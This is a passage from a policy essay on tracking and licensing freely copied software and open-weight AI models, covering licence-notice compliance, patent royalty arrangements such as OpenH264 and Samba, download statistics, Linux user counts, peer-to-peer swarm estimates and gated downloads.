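Large organisations with legal resources did not do much better. Among 462 models and datasets from the 15 most-followed verified organisations in the sample, only seven had both the licence text and a copyright notice. Jewitt and colleagues suspect that the design of the sites explains much of the gap. GitHub users conventionally put a licence file in a project's main folder, whereas Hugging Face users state the licence as a label on the model's description page.

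The finding that 95.8% of models lack a licence text applies to the 4,077 models in the audit, not to everything on Hugging Face. *Hugging Face Licensing* (2026), by the technology analyst firm RedMonk, found that almost 70% of models on the site carry no licence at all. The audit also left out models whose developers do not declare their training data, and only 7.1% declare it. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026), a study of licence labels with the same limitation, notes that developers who disclose their data may comply better or worse than the rest. The scanner may have missed some licence texts in unusual places, but the search method found 93.6% of the relevant material when checked against full scans, so missed texts can account for only a small part of the shortfall.

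A developer who owns a model does not need permission to distribute it, so a missing licence text does not necessarily mean that the publisher has broken the licence. But anyone who redistributes the model must pass on a notice that the developer never supplied. They can find the standard wording of the MIT licence, but only the developer can say whose name belongs in the copyright line. Jewitt and colleagues warn that reusing a model released this way may fall outside the licence.

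Notices also get lost when developers build models into applications. Of 2,104 links from a fully documented model to an application, only 121 (5.75%) preserved the model's copyright notice. Some of the other applications may not have owed a notice, because an application can fetch the model from Hugging Face when it runs instead of including the weights, and its developer is then arguably not redistributing the model. Still, the audit is strong evidence that people neglect even a duty that takes almost no effort and requires no contact with anyone.

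A notice inside the copy also reaches only people who get a copy. Yuskeselieva (2026), in *Beyond the source code*, describes the case of Cursor, whose coding tool had over a million daily users. In March 2026 Cursor launched a model built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor accessed Kimi through a third company's servers and did not mention it at the launch, but an outside developer discovered the connection. Moonshot called the arrangement an authorised partnership, so there may have been no breach. But Cursor's users never received the weights, so they never saw the licence file that came with them.

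### One notice for each release

In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption software, and some American sites screened people before letting them download it. Posting the source code on an open website could count as an export, since anyone abroad could download it. In January 2000 the Bureau of Export Administration, the Commerce Department agency then responsible for these controls, began allowing programmers to publish encryption source code without applying for a licence, provided they notified the bureau by the time of publication.

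The notice could be a single email giving the web address of the code. The programmer had to send another email if the code moved to a new address, but not if it was updated at the same one. The programmer could instead send the government a copy of the code, but then had to send a new copy whenever the encryption functions changed.

The rule did not require the programmer to find out who downloaded the code. It still prohibited people from knowingly sending encryption to embargoed countries, but simply posting code where anyone could download it did not count as knowingly sending it there. Posting also did not trigger the duty to make enquiries under the government's know-your-customer guidance for exporters. The government thus stopped trying to identify recipients and accepted knowing only what Americans had published and where.

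In March 2021 the bureau, by then called the Bureau of Industry and Security, dropped the email requirement for most published encryption source code but kept it for "non-standard cryptography", which roughly means methods that no recognised standards body has adopted and nobody has otherwise published. A programmer who publishes an implementation of AES, a standard cipher, no longer has to tell anyone, but someone whose code uses a secret, home-made cipher still does. Presumably the government learned little from emails about yet another implementation of a well-known cipher.

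This duty is feasible because it attaches to an event that the publisher controls. Suppose a distributor sends out 10,000 copies of a program and the recipients make another 10,000, as in the earlier example with m = 0.5:

| Duty | Who must act | Messages to the authority |
|---|---|---|
| Notice for each copy | Everyone who makes a copy | 20,000 |
| Licence text inside each copy | Everyone who passes one on | None |
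| Release notice | The publisher | 1 |

The publisher knows it has published the program, knows the address, and can send the email before the first download. Nothing recipients do afterwards adds to its duty to report. Publishing on the internet also requires a connection, so anyone who can make the release can report it. A castaway who copies a program for a friend on the island has not published it on the internet, so has nothing to report.

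The same would be true of model weights. OpenAI could have reported the release of gpt-oss-120b with one email, however many million times people later downloaded it. The email would have given an authority the publisher's name and the file's location, which is enough to examine the model or ask the publisher about it. It would not have shown who had the model or how many copies existed.

If everyone who publishes a modified model must send a notice, each publisher could comply easily, but the agency might struggle to read all the notices. Hugging Face already had 1.9 million models in August 2025. The agency would probably need a threshold, such as a minimum size or a list of dangerous capabilities, much as the United States eventually limited its encryption notices to unusual methods.

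Requiring only a release notice can still fail the Dissident test. If a programmer wants to publish a program anonymously because the government would punish its author, having to notify that government only once doesn't help.

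## How royalties were collected without counting copies

Patent holders have collected royalties on freely copied software by charging for something other than each copy. The best-documented example is OpenH264, a video program that the network-equipment company Cisco announced in October 2013. Anyone may copy its source code, and Cisco pays the patent royalties on the ready-to-run version.

H.264 is a standard method of compressing video. The companies with patents on it license them together through a patent pool, which MPEG LA ran at the time. In 2010 someone asked MPEG LA whether a program that used H.264 needed a licence if it was given away. MPEG LA replied that its licences "do not make any distinction for products offered for free" (O'Callahan, 2010, *H.264 Licensing And Free Software*). If nobody had paid the royalty on a product, everyone in the supply chain was liable, including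 its users.

Mozilla, which makes the free web browser Firefox, refused to buy a licence. O'Callahan, one of its developers, explained in *Video, Freedom And Mozilla* (2010) that people who receive Firefox's code should be able to modify and redistribute it without losing any of its functions. Mozilla's Brendan Eich later wrote in *Cisco's H.264 Good News* (2013) that Mozilla could have afforded the fee, but every project that built on Firefox would have had to negotiate and buy its own licence.

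### How OpenH264 works

Cisco publishes the source code of OpenH264 under the permissive BSD licence and also offers a binary, the compiled file that a computer can run. Firefox downloads this binary to each user's machine instead of including it in the browser. Cisco pays the royalties to MPEG LA, so neither Mozilla nor the user owes anything.

Cisco (2014) lists the patent licence's conditions in the text that accompanies the binary. The user's device must download the binary separately, and nobody may combine it with other software beforehand. The user must be able to switch the binary off, and the program that uses it must credit Cisco and reproduce the licence text. Cisco explains in its *FAQ* that it had to package and distribute the binary itself to take responsibility for the royalties.

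Cisco's licence does not cover copies that recipients make for one another, so only the copies Cisco supplies matter for royalties. Cisco could count those downloads, although someone who reinstalls Firefox might be counted twice. Above a certain number of downloads, it does not need an accurate count.

### A cap on the royalty

Via LA, which now runs the H.264 pool, publishes the royalty rates. A unit is a decoder, an encoder, or a product containing one of each. The first 100,000 units in a year are free, the next 4.9 million cost $0.20 each, and any beyond that cost $0.10 each. Since 2017, the cap for each enterprise has been $9.75 million a year.

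The units at $0.20 cost $980,000 in all. That leaves $8.77 million before the licensee reaches the cap, enough for 87.7 million units at $0.10. The cap therefore takes effect at:

5,000,000 + ($9,750,000 − $980,000) / $0.10 = 92,700,000 units

| Units in a year | Royalty without a cap | Royalty with the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $0 | $0 |
| 5,000,000 | $980,000 | $980,000 |
| 50,000,000 | $5,480,000 | $5,480,000 |
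| 92,700,000 | $9,750,000 | $9,750,000 |
| 500,000,000 | $50,480,000 | $9,750,000 |

A licensee pays nothing for units beyond 92.7 million, so it needs to know only that it has passed that threshold. If it isn't sure, it can pay $9.75 million and stop counting.

When Firefox began using OpenH264 in 2014, the royalty cap was $6.5 million, reached at 60.2 million units. Mozilla's chief technology officer, quoted by Cisco, expected hundreds of millions of Firefox users to benefit, so downloads for Firefox alone could well have passed that number.

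Cisco also sold H.264 products of its own, which would have used up part of the cap. If it sold 10 million units that year, it would already have owed $1.48 million, and supplying Firefox could have added at most $5.02 million, however many people downloaded the binary. If it sold more than 60.2 million, Firefox would have added nothing. BlogGeek.me, a blog about video calling on the web, reported speculation that Cisco was at or near the cap. If so, that would help explain the offer. Cisco also had a commercial motive, since it wanted other companies' products to be able to exchange video with its own.

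O'Callahan pointed out that a small project that instead tried to stay within the 100,000 free units could end up in debt if more people than expected downloaded the program. Uncertainty is also expensive in the middle of the schedule, where a 10% error in a count of around 50 million units changes the royalty by half a million dollars.

OpenH264 supports End Software Patents' objections to a maximum fee. A large company could afford to pay the cap, and its payment covers only its own binary.

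### The same program from another source

A developer who changes OpenH264 and compiles the result has copyright permission to do so but no patent licence from Cisco. Cisco says such developers may get their own licence from MPEG LA or the patent owners, "or proceed at your own risk".

Even an identical copy of Cisco's binary may lack a patent licence. Some Firefox users worried that Cisco could hide something harmful in the binary, and Eich proposed that volunteers compile the published source code and check whether the result matched Cisco's file bit for bit. If it did, the patent licence would still cover only the file that came from Cisco. It is less clear whether someone who copies Cisco's binary from a friend's computer is covered. The BSD licence allows the copying, but the patent licence depends on a separate download, so a copy made this way probably falls outside it.

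People whose computers could not run Cisco's binaries gained little. TenFourFox's developers, who maintained a version of Firefox for old PowerPC Macs, complained in 2013 that the binaries were unlikely to work on their machines. They could adapt the source code, but would then have to pay for a patent licence. Cisco also offered no binary for iPhones at first, because Apple did not let installed apps download new modules.

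The licence also limits the binary to personal use and other uses that bring in no payment, and includes a warning that broadcasters may need a separate licence. Cisco does not promise to pay if patent holders outside the pool make claims.

jxself, a free-software critic, argued that H.264 would be royalty-free only if the patent licence passed to anyone who came into possession of a copy, wherever they got it. Eich also called the arrangement an incomplete solution, and hoped for codecs that anyone could modify, recompile and redistribute without a fee. For most Firefox users the difference had little practical effect, since they were never going to compile a codec.

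### One payment for Samba

Samba is a free program that lets computers running GNU/Linux and similar systems share files and printers with Windows machines. Its developers needed to know the protocols, or rules, that Windows machines use to communicate. In March 2004 the European Commission found that Microsoft had abused its monopoly and ordered it to provide this information to competitors.

Microsoft offered a licence with a royalty for each user. FSFE's *Microsoft seeking to bypass decisions of European Court* (2005) raised the usual objection about counting copies and added that FSFE would accept only a single payment.

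Microsoft lost its appeal in September 2007 and offered new terms the next month. Andrew Tridgell, Samba's creator, described them in *Freeing up the Windows workgroup protocols* (2007). A licensee would get the documents for a single fee of €10,000, but a patent licence would require a further royalty. Tridgell called this a per-copy royalty and rejected it as incompatible with free software.

The European Commission's *Antitrust* (2007) gives the royalty rate for a licence including patents as 0.4%, reduced from 5.95%. This was a share of revenue, according to a Reuters report quoted on LWN, a Linux news site. A company could have calculated the royalty from its accounts, but a percentage of sales still conflicts with version 2 of the GPL. The Foundation for a Free Information Infrastructure, which campaigns against software patents, complained in *EU tells open source to start paying MS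 patent tax* (2007) that the terms effectively excluded open-source competitors.

Microsoft charged for each copy under a separate licensing programme. LWN gives the example of a free print server, whose developers would have owed $8 for every download. At that rate, 10,000 downloads would have cost $80,000.

Samba's developers chose the single fee and negotiated changes to the terms. In December 2007 a new non-profit, the Protocol Freedom Information Foundation, signed the agreement and paid the €10,000. Free-software developers could then become its subcontractors, promise to keep the documents confidential, and use them to write code that they could publish under the GPL. Samba (2007) announced that developers, vendors and users would owe no per-copy royalties.

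This worked because Microsoft was selling access to documents that were not distributed with Samba. The foundation had to know which developers had read them, but nobody had to know who used the program. Developers could also give up their access, and Tridgell (2007), in *The PFIF Agreement*, explained that their duty of confidentiality ended three months later.

Microsoft kept its patents but had to list the ones it considered relevant, and the developers had to write code that avoided them. In return, Microsoft promised not to use any unlisted patent against people who developed or distributed software based on the documents. The promise extended to third parties, including people who modified Samba and passed it on. It did not protect a modified version that used a listed patent, and Microsoft could add new patents to the list if it gave enough warning.

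Samba's case therefore shows that a single payment for information can replace a royalty on each user. Tridgell had wanted a flat fee for all of Microsoft's relevant patents, but the Commission did not think it could require one, so the case does not show that a free project can license patents the same way.

### Fluendo's MP3 decoder

The MP3 audio format had patents too, and the electronics company Thomson managed the licences. It offered a combined patent and software licence for decoders at $0.75 a unit or a one-time fee of $60,000. The one-time fee was cheaper for anyone who expected to distribute more than 80,000 copies, and licensees who paid it didn't have to count copies.

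In an August 2002 statement, reproduced in *New MP3 License Terms Demand $0.75 Per Decoder*, Thomson wrote that it had never charged a per-unit royalty on freely distributed software decoders. It treated commercial sales differently, which caused trouble for programs under the GPL because that license lets recipients sell them.

In December 2005 Fluendo (2005), a multimedia software company, released an MP3 decoder for GNU/Linux and Unix. It gave away a binary with a patent licence and published the source code under the MIT licence. Distributions, the projects and companies that assemble complete GNU/Linux systems, could include the decoder at no cost under an agreement with Fluendo.

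These terms were more flexible than Cisco's. In *Royalty free gstreamer plug-in*, a thread on a Fedora mailing list, Fluendo's Thomas Vander Stichele (2005) explained that Red Hat, which sponsors the free distribution Fedora, could sign a contract and compile the source code itself, and Fluendo's patent licence would cover the resulting binaries. Barnes (2005) quoted him in the same thread as saying that most distributions had avoided MP3 because the existing decoders were under the GPL. The MIT licence removed that obstacle, but Barnes replied that it did not address the patents.

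Fedora did not accept the offer. Sundaram (2005) acknowledged that the decoder cost nothing but noted that patents still restricted it in many regions. A contract between Red Hat and Fluendo would have let Red Hat distribute its own binaries, but anyone who modified Fedora and recompiled the decoder would presumably have needed another contract. On Fluendo's side, *Major stuff from Fluendo* acknowledged that the decoder was technically not free software because of the patents, and that only two media players, Banshee and Totem, could be shipped with it at the time.

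Fluendo sold its decoders for other formats at €7 each, with discounts for bundles, according to *Fluendo media decoders sound bad to open source advocates*. A company that sells a binary can pay a patent holder from each sale. Fluendo could afford to give the MP3 decoder away if the free decoder brought customers to its shop, though it is uncertain whether it did.

### Devices, services and blank discs

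Patent holders can avoid counting software copies by charging for the hardware instead. Firefox OS, Mozilla's former free operating system for phones, used the H.264 codec built into the phone's hardware, and Eich noted that the manufacturers paid the fee. The royalty stayed the same however often people copied the software. But the licence applies only to the handset, so it does not cover someone who moves the software to a device without a licensed codec.

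Patent holders collected royalties this way for many years on MPEG-2, an older video format. Via LA lists a royalty of $2.50 per consumer product from 2002, which fell to $0.35 by 2018.

Some patent holders have charged different royalties for devices and software. For AAC, an audio format, Internet News' *Dolby's 'Air Apparent' Terms to MPEG-2 Audio* reported royalties on consumer devices that varied with volume. The royalty on software decoders for personal computers was $0.25 per audio channel, up to $25,000 a year for each company. A stereo decoder has two channels, so a company reached the cap at 50,000 copies a year. This cap was much lower than the one for H.264.

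More recently, Via LA added a separate "VVC Free Software" category to its licence for VVC, a newer video standard. Royalties on free software and other products are jointly capped at $30 million a year. Via LA has partly recognised that people distribute codecs without charging, but only very large companies benefit from a cap that high.

Streaming companies pay according to the size of the service. In 2026, Via LA introduced new H.264 streaming terms for companies without an existing licence. Streaming Media's *H.264 Streaming Fees* gives a list price of $4.5 million a year for a service with at least 100 million subscribers, and $100,000 for the smallest services. Social networks pay according to their monthly users. Because the fees come in bands, the operator needs only a rough count of its users, which it can get from the accounts on its own servers. The operator of a closed AI model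 can likewise charge for access without counting copies, because there are none outside its control.

Governments have dealt with home copying of music by putting a levy on blank discs, tapes or recording equipment. The manufacturer or importer pays the levy and adds it to the price. Under the US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, the levy on blank digital audio media is 3% of the manufacturer's or importer's price. The money goes to musicians and publishers according to sales and broadcasts, which collecting bodies can estimate from samples.

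Suppose a levy on 10 million discs raises $2 million, and a sample suggests that one songwriter accounts for 1% of the music people copy. The songwriter receives $20,000 without anyone counting copies. An error in the sample changes each musician's share, but not how much the manufacturer owes. The method is unfair to people who fill a disc with their own recordings. The levy also covers only private copying, so paying it would not give anyone the right to publish a modified program.

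Programmers who wanted to be paid for their own freely copied software also looked for payers they could identify. Deutsch's *Licensing Alternatives for Freely Redistributable Software* (1996) describes the licence for Ghostscript, a program for displaying and printing documents. People could copy Ghostscript without paying, but they generally could not charge for it. A company that wanted to include it in a commercial product had to buy a different licence, so the author only had to negotiate with such companies. Ghostscript was not free software under the first licence, because that licence restricted selling it.

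### Why modified copies were left out

| Arrangement | Who pays | What sets the payment | Patent cover for modified copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenH264 | Cisco | Units supplied, up to a cap | None from Cisco |
| Samba | A non-profit foundation | One fee for documents | Only against patents that Microsoft did not list |
| Fluendo's MP3 decoder | Fluendo | Thomson offered a unit price or a lump sum | Requires a contract with Fluendo or a separate licence |
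| Codec in a phone | The manufacturer | Handsets sold | None outside the licensed handset |

In the patent cases, the payer owed either a royalty based on a number it could look up or a sum that did not depend on such a number. The right to redistribute modified versions was harder to obtain, but the difficulty of counting copies does not explain why. Once Cisco reaches the cap, it pays $9.75 million whether people use 100 million copies of its binary or a billion. MPEG LA could have accepted the same sum for every version of OpenH264, including those modified by others, and nobody would have had to count copies.

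If the licence had covered more than Cisco's binary, any company could have built its products on OpenH264 and stopped paying for a licence of its own. By limiting the licence to that binary, the patent holders could let Firefox users watch video and still charge the manufacturers and software companies that wanted to build H.264 into their own products.

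## What download logs and surveys can count

Cisco could count the copies of OpenH264 it paid for because they all came from its own server. A host's log of model downloads leaves out the copies people make afterwards. Still, people have found ways to estimate how many machines run a free operating system, or how many people are sharing a file, and some of these estimates are good enough for many purposes.

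### What a server log records

When a computer asks a server for a file, the server can add a line to its log. The documentation for *mirrors-countme*, a tool for counting Fedora users, includes a sample line with the computer's network address, the time, the file requested, a code for the outcome, the number of bytes sent and the name of the program that made the request.

Hugging Face sells publishers a similar log for their models. The company replaces each account or network address with a hash, a code the publisher cannot reverse, and adds the country and region. Publishers can count distinct downloaders from these hashes only roughly, because someone who downloads a model at home and again at work without logging in is counted twice, and two colleagues on the same office connection may be counted as one person.

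The number of downloads can also be very different from the number of copies or users:

| What happens | Downloads in the log | Copies that remain | People using the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A student downloads a model, deletes it and downloads it again | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| A company downloads a model once and puts it on 500 servers for 100,000 customers | 1 | 500 | 100,000 |
| A test program downloads a model every night for a year and deletes it each time | 365 | 0 | 0 |
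| An engineer copies a model from a colleague's disk | 0 | 1 more | 1 more |

### Hugging Face's counting rule

Hugging Face calls the files it uses to count downloads "query files". The default is config.json, a small file that describes the model's structure. Every request for a query file adds one to the count, including a HEAD request, which retrieves information about a file without downloading it.

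The count can therefore rise when nobody has received the weights, for example when a program only checks whether config.json has changed. It can also stay at zero while people download the model. According to a reply in the forum thread *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing*, this commonly happens because the publisher did not include a recognised query file or because users' programs fetched the weights without requesting that file.

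Hugging Face makes an exception for GGUF, a format that packs a whole model into one file, and counts requests for every GGUF file. Publishers often put several versions of a model in the same folder, so a user who copies the whole folder adds several downloads to the total, though Hugging Face says most people take only one version. For datasets, Hugging Face counts everything that one network address fetches within five minutes as a single download, according to its *Datasets Download Stats*.

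Even the totals for past downloads can change. In *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, users discussed all-time counts that fell from one day to the next. Hugging Face may have been correcting earlier figures, but one participant noted that nobody outside the company could tell whether it was.

### Automated downloads and missing copies

Programmers often run automated tests whenever they change their code, and each test may start on a blank machine that has to download the same model again. For example, the tests for vLLM, a popular program for running models, automatically download OPT-125M, a small language model that hardly anyone uses (Longpre et al., 2025, *Economies of Open Intelligence*).

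Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, expect automated downloads to inflate the figures especially for small models. About three-quarters of the downloads they tracked were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. Some of those downloads must come from people who want a model that fits on a laptop, but the public figures do not separate them from automated downloads.

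Other practices make the figures too low. Lambert and Brand note that a company may download a model only once, and that cloud services may keep a cached copy for their customers. People also get models from other hosts, such as ModelScope.

Other developers also convert models into formats that run on smaller machines and upload the results under their own names. Downloads of a converted version count toward the converter's total instead of the original developer's. Constellation Research, an analyst firm, quotes a 2026 Hugging Face report that ranks Unsloth, an account that publishes such conversions, as the third-largest source of derivatives on the site, after Alibaba's Qwen and Google. Many of Unsloth's models are versions of Qwen.

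These errors mostly affect different models, so they do not cancel out. Automated tests mostly inflate the figures for small or old models, while caches and private installations hide the use of models that companies run on a large scale. So multiplying every download count by the same correction factor would not give the number of copies.

### Five years of downloads from Hugging Face

Longpre and colleagues had better data than the public figures. Hugging Face gave them its weekly download history from June 2020 to August 2025, which counts at most one download per user per model per day. They left out models with fewer than 200 downloads, which reduced 1.88 million models to 851,000 but kept 97.6% of all downloads. They report a total of 2.2 billion downloads in their abstract and 1.7 billion "unique" ones in their introduction.

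For more detail, the researchers took the 200 most-downloaded models from each of the 265 weeks. Many models appeared in more than one week, so the combined list had only 2,875 models, which accounted for about half of all downloads. Trained annotators then recorded each model's size, design, training data and other features.

Old models still had a surprisingly large share of downloads, because outdated software keeps loading them. The main analysis therefore counts only downloads of models that were less than a year old when downloaded. This removes many automated downloads, but also downloads by people with good reasons to keep using an older model. The researchers repeated the analysis with a six-month limit and with no limit. In each case, downloads first became less concentrated among a few models and developers, then more concentrated again in 2025.

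Google, Meta and OpenAI together received 40–60% of downloads before late 2022. Their share then fell sharply as the shares of independent developers, and later Chinese companies, grew. The average downloaded model had 17 times as many parameters in 2025 as in 2020. Models with disclosed and available training data received 79.3% of downloads in 2022 but 39% in 2025.

Most of these findings concern shares and trends, which are easier to estimate than totals. If automated programs doubled every model's downloads, each model's share would stay the same, but doubling only small models' downloads would distort the shares, so the researchers' filters matter. Longpre and colleagues treat downloads as a proxy for relative attention and reuse, and caution that downloads do not directly measure how many people have deployed a model.

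### Adoption in 2026

Lambert and Brand followed about 1,500 language models and put their cumulative downloads at 2.04 billion by March 2026, six times as many as a year earlier. Qwen models accounted for 942 million of these. Longpre and colleagues had earlier given a similar total for 851,000 models of all kinds. Downloads had grown quickly in the meantime, but Lambert and Brand also relied largely on public figures, which count repeated downloads by the same user.

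According to theCUBE Research, another analyst firm, there were 2.96 million public model repositories by August 2026, and 1.5% of them accounted for 99.2% of downloads. A host studying adoption could therefore ignore nearly all of its models and still cover almost all downloads.

Counting the text that models process measures use more directly. OpenRouter, a gateway that passes developers' requests to models run by many companies, counts tokens, the words or parts of words that a language model reads and writes. Its *AI Model Rankings* (2026), with data up to 9 September, lists Hy4 preview, from the Chinese company Tencent, first with 19.7 trillion tokens.

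That figure does not measure how many copies exist, because one company can process an enormous amount of text with a few copies on its own servers. OpenRouter warns that its rankings cover only its own traffic, and that tokens are not a count of users or requests. Its traffic is only a small part of the market. Aubakirova and Midha (2025) report in *State of AI* that OpenRouter had begun to handle more than a trillion tokens a day, while OpenAI's API alone averaged about 8.6 trillion.

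Researchers can also check which models scientific papers mention. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that 44.0% of the 2026 papers that used a single family of models used an open-weight one. OpenAI's gpt-oss appeared in only 0.7% of papers. But Lambert and Brand found that downloads of gpt-oss-120b were roughly 17 to 20 times their benchmark for a model of its size, so a model can be downloaded often from Hugging Face and still appear in few scientific papers.

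The share of Chinese models also depends heavily on the measure. Hugging Face (2026) put it at 41% of the past year's downloads, and other sources give figures from 17% to 73%:

| What the researchers counted | Share of Chinese models |
|---|---|
| Downloads of models less than a year old, all types, August 2024 to August 2025 (Longpre and colleagues) | 17.1% |
| Downloads over the past year, as of spring 2026 (Hugging Face) | 41% |
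| Cumulative downloads of about 1,500 language models, to March 2026 (Lambert and Brand) | about 56% |
| Use of open-weight models in 2026 papers with a single model family (*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*) | 60.5% |
| Tokens from open models on OpenRouter, January 2026 (Lambert and Brand) | 72.7% |

The lowest figure comes from the earliest period and includes image and speech models. It is probably also low because many people download converted copies of Chinese models from other accounts. One such account, lmstudio-community, had 16.4% of the downloads in that ranking, more than DeepSeek and Qwen combined. All the measures show that Chinese models are widely used, but a regulator who wanted a precise market share would first have to define the market.

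### How Linux projects estimate their users

Free operating systems had the problem of counting copies long before open-weight models did. Debian asks users to join a survey called the popularity contest, or popcon. Those who agree install a program that reports each week which software is on the machine and when they last used it. Debian's *Popularity-contest Frequently Asked Questions* explains that each machine has a random identification number, so that its new report replaces the old one. Debian deletes reports after 20 days at most and publishes only combined totals.

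Debian's survey page shows 297,497 current reports. Debian also counts the machines that have used each program in the past 30 days, so its survey, unlike a download log, can distinguish software people use from software they merely have.

The survey counts only people who volunteer. In the thread *Please verify Gnome and KDE wiki articles for correctness* (2023), Dan Ritter complained that "nobody who is at all privacy conscious opts-in", though he agreed that the survey should be voluntary. The number of reports may also change because people become more or less willing to send them. Reports rose from 19,941 in November 2006 to 69,503 a year later. The developer Joey Hess, quoted in the thread *Debian popcon will soon pass 70 000 submissions* (2008), described this as growth in the number of people choosing to report.

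Cloned computers can also make the figure too low. NeuroDebian's *Popularity Statistics* warns that if an administrator sets up several computers by cloning one, they all share an identification number and count as one computer unless someone changes the number.

Estimating the number of users from survey reports requires guessing what share of users report. Devuan, an offshoot of Debian, had just under 1,300 reports in 2017. *Six weeks of Devuan Popularit…* (2017) assumed that these represented 5–20% of installations, partly because administrators rarely enable the survey on servers, and estimated 6,000 to 25,000 machines. The same assumption would give Debian between 1.5 million and 6 million machines, but nobody has established that it applies there. In LWN's *Comments on "Removing Guix from Debian"* (2025), one reader who had looked up the number of reports had "no idea" whether it represented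 10% or 20% of all installations.

Fedora used to count the network addresses that contacted its servers for updates. As Fedora's *DNF Better Counting* (2019) explains, shared addresses made this count too low, and laptops that moved between networks made it too high. Fedora considered giving each machine an identification number but decided against it for privacy reasons.

Since Fedora 32, each machine has added a "countme" marker to one randomly chosen update request per week. Fedora adds up the marked requests to count the machines that checked in that week, without having to recognise any of them. Machines send the marker to Fedora's central server before they fetch updates from a mirror, so Fedora can count them even if they use mirrors.

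The marker also shows roughly how long ago someone installed the system: in the past week, up to a month ago, up to six months ago, or earlier. Test machines that last only a few days never leave the youngest group. *FYI on how DNF countme avoids counting Fedora's QA* describes how Fedora can estimate the number of temporary machines by comparing the number in that group with the number of slightly older machines a week later.

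In June 2026, Fedora's project leader, Jef Spaleta, reported almost a million machines in a week, 9% more than a year earlier. Because the marker is on by default, Fedora probably misses a smaller share of its users than Debian does, but people can turn it off, and machines that never go online don't send it. Brockmeier (2026) writes in *The state of Fedora in 2026* that the Cloud edition appeared to have lost nearly 65% of its machines in a year, and that some machines had shown up "instantly as 25 weeks old". Spaleta said he did not understand the graph.

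This method would not work for weights. A Fedora machine can send the marker during its regular checks for updates, but a weights file has no code to run and needs no updates. The program that loads the model could report instead, but if that program is free software, users can remove the reporting feature. Even if they keep it, it could not report from a computer without a network connection.

### How researchers measure a peer-to-peer swarm

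The people sharing a file over BitTorrent at a given time are called a swarm. To measure one, a researcher writes a program that repeatedly requests participants' addresses from the tracker. In *Pushing BitTorrent Locality to the Limit* (2010), trackers usually returned 50 to 200 addresses per request, along with the total number of participants. The researchers calculated how many requests they needed to find at least 90% of the swarm.

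Suppose a swarm has n participants and each list contains N of them, chosen at random. A given participant is missing from one list with probability 1 − N/n, and from all of R lists with probability (1 − N/n)^R. The share of the swarm that the researchers can expect to find is therefore:

1 − (1 − N/n)^R

Finding 90% of 10,000 participants takes 114 requests if each request returns a list of 200. *Understanding the evolution of multimedia content in the Internet through BitTorrent glasses* (2017) reports that its researchers could query a tracker only once every 10 to 15 minutes without being blocked. At that rate, one computer would need at least 19 hours, and many participants would have left by then. The researchers therefore spread the requests across computers in several places.

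Crawlers of this kind can be thorough. *Unraveling BitTorrent's File Unavailability* (2009) describes one that collected 98% of the addresses in the swarms it followed. But a crawler that queries only trackers will miss people who rely on the decentralised directory. Tracker operators also sometimes add fake addresses to mislead copyright holders. *Pushing BitTorrent Locality to the Limit* suggests that these might make up a few percent of addresses, too few to bias its results much.

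### Estimating the holders of a model from two samples

When researchers can find only a small part of a group, they can estimate its size from two overlapping samples. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch some, mark them, release them, and later check how many animals in a second catch are marked.

Suppose a model's weights are circulating on a peer-to-peer network. A researcher finds 2,000 holders in one week and 1,500 in the next, with 60 people in both samples. Since 60 is 4% of the second sample, the first sample presumably contained about 4% of all holders:

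2,000 × 1,500 / 60 = 50,000

With only 60 matches, chance alone leaves a range of roughly 39,000 to 65,000. The calculation also assumes that nobody joins or leaves between the samples. *A Survey of Distributed Data Aggregation Algorithms* (2011) mentions this condition when describing a method for estimating the size of peer-to-peer networks. If newcomers had replaced half of the first 2,000 people, the researcher would expect only 30 matches and estimate 100,000 holders, even though there were never more than 50,000 at a time. People whose network addresses change between the samples cause the same error.

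The method also assumes that everyone is equally easy to find. Suppose 15,000 people share the model constantly, 75,000 share it occasionally, and each group supplies half of each sample. The researcher would expect 50 matches among the constant sharers and 10 among the occasional ones. The total is again 60, which gives an estimate of 50,000, although there are 90,000 holders. Statisticians have developed methods for unequal chances of capture, and *Estimating the size of a hidden finite set* (2018) cites several, but these methods still need everyone to have some chance of appearing in a sample.

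People who keep the model on a disk and never share it have no chance of appearing in either sample. If 50,000 people share the model online, the result is the same however many others hold it offline:

| Holders who share online | Holders who stay offline | Expected matches | Estimate | All holders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0 | 60 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| 50,000 | 50,000 | 60 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
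| 50,000 | 1,000,000 | 60 | 50,000 | 1,050,000 |

Larger samples would not help, since even a complete list of the people online would leave out everyone offline. The researcher would need another source of information about offline holders, such as a survey of laboratories, which would depend on people's willingness to answer.

### Using an estimate

An estimate with large errors can still be enough to make a decision. When Debian removed the package manager Guix in 2025, LWN reported that just under 230 machines in the popularity contest had it installed, at a time when one Debian release alone had about 135,000 reports. Even if Guix users were ten times less likely to report than other Debian users, removing it would have affected a small minority.

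Calculating a royalty requires a more precise count. At ten cents a copy, the distributor would owe $5,000 for the 50,000 holders in the example. But the same two samples are also consistent with 90,000 holders, which would make the royalty $9,000, or with a million additional holders offline, which would make it over $100,000. The patent holder and the distributor could agree to use the estimate anyway, but the distributor would be paying a negotiated sum rather than a royalty on each copy.

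The samples would be even less useful to someone who wanted to warn the people holding copies. They contain 3,440 different people, about 7% of the estimated 50,000, and the researcher knows them only by their network addresses. A host that wants names has to ask for them before the download begins.

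## Checking who downloads, and what happens after the first leak

Before a download, a publisher can ask people to accept terms, give contact details, wait for approval or prove who they are. Stricter checks produce better records, but they take more of everyone's time and leave the publisher holding more personal information.

| Check | What the publisher learns | What it costs | How to get past it |
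|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting terms | That somebody agreed at a certain time | A few seconds | Click the button |
| Contact details | A name and an email address | A minute, and some privacy | Use a false name and a new email account |
| Manual approval | The same details, and perhaps an employer and a purpose | Staff time, and a wait for the applicant | Invent a plausible project |
| Verified identity | A name that matches a document, or that an institution has confirmed | Work on every applicant, and a store of sensitive records | Forge a document, or get the file from someone with access |

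The first three checks mostly depend on what applicants say about themselves. The fourth confirms identity more reliably, but a person with a genuine passport can still misuse a model or give it to a friend.

### Gated models on Hugging Face

Hugging Face's *Gated models* explains how a developer can require users to log in and share their username and email address before downloading a model. By default, users get access as soon as they agree to share these details with the developer, but the developer can choose to approve each request by hand.

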